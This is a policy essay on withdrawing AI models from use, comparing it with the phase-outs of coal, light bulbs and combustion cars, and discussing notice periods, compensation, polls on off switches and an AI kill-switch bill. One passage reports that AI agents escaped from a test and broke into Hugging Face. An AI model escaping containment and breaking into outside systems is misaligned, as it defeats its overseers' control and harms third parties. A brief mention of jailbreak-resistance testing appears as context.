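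Mandates can also favour large suppliers. Of the moves Kim could trace, 68% to 74% kept the application with the company that had retired the model, and only 8% switched it entirely to a rival. A developer with a newer model ready can therefore keep most of its customers when a government order withdraws a product, while a start-up with only one model would lose all of them.

Zhang and colleagues found that rivals took about four fifths of an old model's lost share, which seems to contradict this. But the customers they studied had chosen a marketplace that makes switching easy, while 94% of the applications in Kim's study had the model's name written directly into their code. In a growing market, rivals can also gain share through new business, without existing customers moving.

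### What could be done for the losers

Giving users notice is the simplest remedy. OpenAI promises at least six months for most models in its API and Anthropic at least 60 days, but ChatGPT's users got fifteen days for GPT-4o. OpenAI gives organisations more leeway, letting them switch on some older models for a limited time, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Few businesses leave after a shutdown, so Kim argues that developers would lose few customers by giving longer notice. Developers would still need to keep computers running for a model that hardly anyone uses.

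Longer notice before an unsafe model is withdrawn saves businesses money but prolongs the harm. Extending the notice from 60 days to a year adds about 44 weeks. If the extra time saved 5,000 businesses $3,000 each, they would save $15 million altogether. A model that does $1 million of harm a week would do about $44 million more in that time. With these savings, the longer notice is worth giving only if the weekly harm is below roughly $340,000. Often the developer could disable the dangerous feature at once and give a year's notice for everything else.

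Better warnings would help without delaying the retirement. Developers usually email the account that set up access to the model, but that account may belong to a contractor who left long ago. Kim found that some businesses learned of a retirement only when their requests failed. Kim suggests putting a warning in the responses the model sends to software, where the people running the software would see it.

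A cap on the successor's price would protect people who could only just afford the old model. Suppose a developer charged $2 for a given amount of text and wants to charge $5 for the same amount from the new model, which costs $3 to run. A cap at the old price would save customers $3 each time, but the developer would lose $1 and might therefore delay the new model or offer these customers a weaker one. That would be a poor outcome if the new model is safer. Limiting the cap to existing customers for six months would do less damage, though it would not help new customers or people who had used the old model for free.

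Funding migration helps users who cannot afford to switch, as the Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries. If taxpayers pay, the developer has less reason to avoid selling unsafe models. Making the developer pay would be fairer when the fault is in its product, just as a carmaker pays to repair a recalled car. But some developers could not afford it, and a company expecting such a bill might keep quiet about a flaw. Small firms have the greatest need for payment before the shutdown, because they may not survive a long wait for reimbursement.

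Money would not replace what people attached to GPT-4o said they had lost. Developers could give them more time and an honest explanation, or make the next model feel more like the old one. The last option is the riskiest, because imitating GPT-4o's warmth could bring back the dependence that made some people want it withdrawn.

Researchers mostly need occasional access to old models to repeat earlier work. Wu, for example, used GPT-4o mini to sort the #keep4o posts. Once OpenAI switches the model off, nobody will be able to repeat that step exactly. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, which makes later access possible but does not provide it.

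A developer could run a retired model for approved researchers a few weeks a year at modest cost. Security would be the larger expense if the model were dangerous, because a thief who copied the weights could undo the withdrawal. Some #keep4o posts called for OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights to everyone. That would satisfy both researchers and devoted users, but OpenAI could never withdraw the model again, even if the families suing over it proved their case.

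## What makes a phase-out politically possible

People who expect to lose from a phase-out often try to stop it, and they are most likely to succeed while the old technology still has many users and a profitable industry behind it. A government can respond by using market displacement first and a mandate second. It helps substitutes take customers from the old technology through subsidies, taxes or its own purchases, then bans what remains once few people depend on it. By then most voters have switched, the industry earns its money elsewhere, and the government can afford to compensate those who still lose out.

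Researchers use the term *policy sequencing* for cases where weaker early measures make stricter later ones politically possible. For instance, subsidies that make clean power cheaper can make a carbon tax easier to pass.

Creating demand for a substitute can also weaken an industry's commitment to its old product. *Breaking The ICE?* (Lütkehaus, Gärtner and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 carmakers between 2009 and 2020. Carmakers cut back innovation in combustion engines where governments created demand for electric cars, for example with purchase grants. Research subsidies alone did not clearly have this effect. They may even have had the opposite effect, because a firm with a research grant can explore batteries without taking money from its engine programme.

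### Which policy suits which phase

*Phases of fossil fuel decline* (Nacke, Cherp and Jewell, 2022) divides the decline of coal into three phases, each with its own main risk.

| Phase | Main risk | Suitable policies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal is secure | Nothing changes | Withdraw subsidies, introduce bans, support competitors | South Africa |
| Coal is shrinking | Companies, workers and towns fight back | Keep up the pressure, but compensate firms and retrain workers | United States |
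| Coal is nearly gone | Coal regions never recover | Help new industries get started | Netherlands |

Unlike the simple version of sequencing, this one includes bans in the first phase. A secure industry can keep substitutes from growing at all. In South Africa the state power company, Eskom, refused to sign contracts with independent renewable producers, so cheaper wind and solar could not take its customers. Someone had to weaken Eskom's position before competition could work.

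An early ban also meets the strongest opposition. Nacke and colleagues built their framework from earlier research and used the three countries to illustrate it, so they did not test whether countries that follow the sequence do better. Comparing Britain and Germany, which took very different approaches to phasing out coal power, gives some indication of whether they do.

### Coal in Britain and Germany

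Coal produced about 40% of British electricity in 2012. The following April the government began charging power companies an extra carbon tax, which reached £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2015. Coal plants emit roughly 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and gas plants about 0.4, so the tax then added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and £7 to the cost of gas power. Gas was also getting cheaper, and Britain's gas plants had spare capacity. European pollution rules forced some old coal plants to close, and subsidised wind and solar power expanded. Coal's share fell to 22% in 2015 and 9% in 2016.

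The British government announced a closing date only in November 2015, when it proposed to end coal power by 2025 if gas could replace it. It later moved the date forward to October 2024, and the last plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024. Prices caused most of the decline in coal power, but the date stopped owners from keeping plants in reserve in the hope that coal would become profitable again, as it briefly did during the gas crisis of 2022.

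Germany negotiated its coal phase-out before legislating it. Coal supplied about 35% of the country's electricity in 2018. In January 2019, a commission of companies, unions, coal regions and environmental groups agreed to end its use by 2038. Parliament passed the law in 2020, promising €4.35 billion to the two main companies burning lignite, a soft brown coal mined in Germany. Owners of plants burning hard coal could bid for payments to close, and in the first auction the government paid about €317 million to retire 4.8 gigawatts. One winner was Moorburg, a plant in Hamburg that had opened only in 2015.

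The coal regions were promised far more, €40 billion. That is about €2 million for each of the roughly 20,000 lignite jobs, although the money is meant for whole regions.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Coal's share when the end date was announced | 22% | About 35% |
| Original end date | 2025 | 2038 |
| Payments to owners for closing | No general scheme | €4.35 billion for lignite, plus auctions for hard coal |
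| Outcome | Last plant closed in 2024 | Coal still supplied more than a fifth of electricity in 2024 |

Britain's approach was faster and cheaper for taxpayers, but its task was also easier. Its mining industry had already collapsed after the strike of 1984–85, and its last deep mine closed in 2015, so few miners remained to oppose the closing date. Germany still had working lignite mines and was closing its nuclear plants at the same time. British mining towns had suffered much of the harm decades earlier. Nacke and colleagues cite research showing that unemployment in Yorkshire stayed above the national average years after its pits closed.

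The German payments may also have been too generous. European carbon prices rose steeply after the law passed, which made lignite less profitable, so some plants might have closed early without compensation. In 2022 RWE, the larger lignite company, agreed to stop burning lignite by 2030, eight years ahead of the legal deadline. The agreement did not cover the lignite region in eastern Germany, which kept the 2038 date.

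### Four processes of decline

Prices are only part of how a technology declines. Bento, Nuñez-Jimenez and Kittner, in *Decline processes in technological innovation systems*, reviewed 66 articles on incandescent light bulbs, oil heating, nuclear power and combustion cars. They identified four processes:

- *Delegitimation*: the public and officials come to see the technology as unacceptable.
- *Guidance toward exit*: companies and investors stop expecting it to have a future.
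- *Resource demobilization*: money, skilled workers and suppliers go elsewhere.
- *Market decline*: sales fall.

All four factors contributed in every case and reinforced one another. Delegitimation usually came early, and market decline became more important later. That order weakens the case for waiting until the market has shrunk a technology before the government acts. Sales of incandescent bulbs collapsed as the dates for banning them approached, so the bans caused much of the market's decline.

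Oil heating in the United States, by contrast, declined with little pressure from national rules. Local groups worried about pollution worked with banks and gas companies, which offered better loans for gas heating than homeowners could get for a new oil boiler. Between 2009 and 2015, the share of homes in the Northeast that heated with oil fell from 29% to 23%.

Bento and colleagues chose technologies that were already declining, so their finding can't show whether the four processes are enough to end a technology. Some of these processes may also be at work in technologies that survive.

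In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Executives lost their jobs, some went to prison, and sales fell, yet diesel cars are still on sale in Europe. In *Technology discontinuation as a continuous process*, Sardo and Pfotenhauer attribute this to people judging diesel by two environmental standards. It pollutes city air more than petrol but typically emits less carbon dioxide per kilometre, so its defenders could answer complaints about air quality by talking about the climate.

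Germany adopted a nuclear phase-out in 2002, but a new government extended the plants' lives in 2010. Within months of the March 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, the same government reversed itself, and the last plants closed in 2023. The accident had such a large effect partly because Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades, a phase-out plan already existed, and a growing renewable energy industry stood to gain from the closures.

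### How opponents changed the rules on bulbs and cars

In 2007 the US Congress set efficiency standards that ordinary incandescent bulbs could not meet. Large manufacturers supported the law because they could earn more from advanced bulbs than from cheap ones, and because they preferred one national standard to different rules in each state. European lamp makers had similar reasons, and their trade association considered proposing a phase-out before any regulation existed.

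Conservative Republicans later campaigned against the American standards as an attack on consumer choice. A repeal bill failed in the House of Representatives in 2011, but Congress cut off money for enforcement. The manufacturers opposed repeal because they had already invested in the new bulbs.

The manufacturers changed sides when the government extended the rules in January 2017 to more kinds of bulb, including many decorative ones. Their trade association challenged the extension in court. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2019 and declined to apply a stricter limit due in 2020. The Biden administration restored both in 2022. The original standards stayed in force throughout, and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) kept replacing older bulbs because they used far less power and lasted much longer. The dispute delayed the last stage of the phase-out, when opponents were defending bulbs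 that manufacturers were not yet ready to replace.

In Europe, opponents had much more time. The European Union's rule against new combustion cars from 2035 was ready for final approval in March 2023 when Germany, supported by Italy and Poland among others, held it up. Sardo and Pfotenhauer report that these countries' pressure won an exemption for cars running on e-fuels, which are synthetic fuels made with electricity. Carmakers and conservative politicians kept pushing, and the European Commission's December 2025 proposal would let manufacturers keep selling some combustion cars after 2035 if they offset the emissions. The proposal kept the 2035 date and 90% of the emissions cut. By then carmakers had already put billions into electric cars, so few of them wanted the rule repealed, though many wanted it weakened.

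These cases suggest four conditions that make a phase-out easier to pass and keep: a substitute that people can buy, producers who gain from the change, losers whom the government can identify and pay, and a disaster that makes the harm visible. The light-bulb phase-outs needed no disaster, and the diesel scandal shows that a disaster alone is not enough. When the losses fall on a few companies and towns, they are easier to compensate than millions of households would be, but they are also better at organising resistance.

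### What Americans say about an off switch

AI meets some of these conditions, and public opinion appears favourable. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, cites a poll showing 86% support for requiring AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. He does not name the pollster, but the figure matches a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulating advanced AI.

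That survey's question was vaguer. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), respondents had to agree or disagree that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". The question did not mention who would use the switch, what would happen to customers, or any argument against it. It also came straight after two statements about losing control of AI, which may have encouraged agreement.

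Support was lower when the same survey gave arguments on both sides, at 59% for government safety testing and 65% for a formal review before release. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also reports that voters preferred required safeguards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. Those questions were about new systems, but the results suggest how far support for an off switch might fall if people heard the objections.

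In a University of Maryland poll on a policy closer to withdrawal from use, 78% of Americans favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems. Support was 82% among Republicans and 78% among Democrats, and had hardly changed since 2024. Requiring a repair is less drastic than requiring a shutdown, but a company that cannot repair its system might have to switch it off.

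Americans are more divided about emergency powers. In a February poll, 45% opposed using emergency laws to force an AI company to comply with the government and 35% supported it, according to *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. The poll was about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government wanted fewer restrictions on a model. Opinion seems to depend on what the government wants to do with its power, so some opponents might support an order to stop a dangerous model.

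In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But slower progress is a more abstract loss than losing a model one uses every day, and the users who fought to keep GPT-4o organised within hours. A better poll would ask whether people would accept losing their own chatbot for a month while its developer fixed a security flaw.

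### Who would gain from an order

An AI company can gain customers when a rival has to withdraw a model, much as LED makers gained from the end of incandescent bulbs. But it will hesitate to support an order to withdraw the rival's model if its own model has the same flaw. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the government's standard for Fable 5 would stop nearly all new releases if it applied to every company, which gave Anthropic's competitors a reason to worry too.

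A rule requiring one particular safeguard would divide the industry more clearly, because developers that already have it would gain an advantage over those that don't.

The AI industry is publicly divided over regulation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Others in the industry warn that new rules could help China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. A company that supports a general slowdown may still oppose an order against its own product. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it disputed the one order it received and has proposed a high threshold for future ones.

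The people who lose from retiring an AI model are in one respect easier to deal with than those who lose from a coal phase-out, because no region depends on a single model version and the data centre that ran the old model can run its successor. The backlash would come mainly from the developer, businesses that built products on the model, and devoted users. Many of these businesses are small and scattered, so the government would have more trouble finding and compensating them than it had with two lignite companies.

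### The shift in Washington during 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration favoured fewer rules for AI. The Daily Signal's *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* reports that by May 2026 the White House was drafting an order on testing advanced models before release, though officials disagreed about how far to go. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* describes the final version, signed on 2 June, as a modest increase in oversight within a policy that still favoured deregulation. Ten days later the administration issued the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

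A visible incident can persuade legislators to act, but the law they propose may not cover that kind of incident. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill. Lieu uses the break-in to argue for a shutdown power. But the bill might not have applied to the break-in, because it covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. The agents were taking part in a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

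The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But Democrats won the House in the midterms and chose Lieu for their fourth-highest post there, which he takes up in January. He wants Congress to pass the bill before then.

State laws may give the industry a reason to bargain, as they did with light bulbs. Lieu has asked companies whether they would rather deal with the federal government or with fifty states. He would accept federal minimum standards only if states could set stricter ones, but a company seeking one national standard would want to stop states from doing so. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

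Any bill also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. The China argument could protect AI as the climate argument protected diesel, by letting supporters respond to worries about one danger by pointing to another. The public seems less persuaded. About eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue, so both have something to gain by acting.

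### Can sequencing work for AI?

Waiting until a phase-out is popular leaves people exposed to harm in the meantime. Suppose AI systems without a certain safeguard account for 80% of use and do $8 million of harm a month, and that both figures halve at the end of every six months as customers move to safer systems. After 18 months, these systems account for only 10% of use, and a ban would meet little resistance. By then they have done $84 million of harm: $48 million in the first six months, $24 million in the next six and $12 million in the last six. If customers don't care about the safeguard, use may never fall that far.

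A second objection, particular to AI, is that a government that always waited for the last stage of a phase-out would keep banning models that were about to disappear anyway. British coal had a recognisable last stage, when a handful of plants remained and no company planned to build another. An old AI model reaches its last stage within a year or so, and its developer then retires it. By that time newer models, perhaps with the same flaw, have most of the market.

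Supporters of sequencing can answer the second objection by applying the sequence to a practice or a missing safeguard instead of a model version. Models change every few months, but the share that lack a safeguard can fall steadily. In tests in July 2026, FAR.AI found that two leading models resisted attacks that broke others for under $300. Once several companies can offer that level of protection at a reasonable price, a government can require it of the rest, and the companies that already provide it have a commercial reason to support the rule.

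The best response to the harm done while waiting is to announce the ban early and apply it later, which gives companies a reason to build substitutes before the old product has lost its market. *An empirical exploration into the role of phase-out policies* (Rogge, 2016) uses a survey of 390 German firms that made renewable energy equipment or supplied its makers. The firms rated the nuclear phase-out as the most important policy for the future growth of renewable power. The phase-out also seems to have increased their spending on innovation by convincing them that the government was serious. The evidence for this is indirect, because the survey did not ask firms how the phase-out affected their own spending.

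Announcing a rule early also gives opponents time to weaken it, as they did with the 2035 date for cars. AI companies need much less time to adapt than carmakers. A deadline of 12 to 18 months would let most of them add a safeguard when they next replaced a model, and opponents would have only that long to campaign, instead of twelve years.

Sequencing is little help when a model turns out to be dangerous right after release. The model is then at its most popular, it may have no safer substitute, and a few weeks' delay could do serious harm. A government can act quickly in that situation only if legislators have already given it the power, which is easier to do before anyone knows whose model will be retired first.
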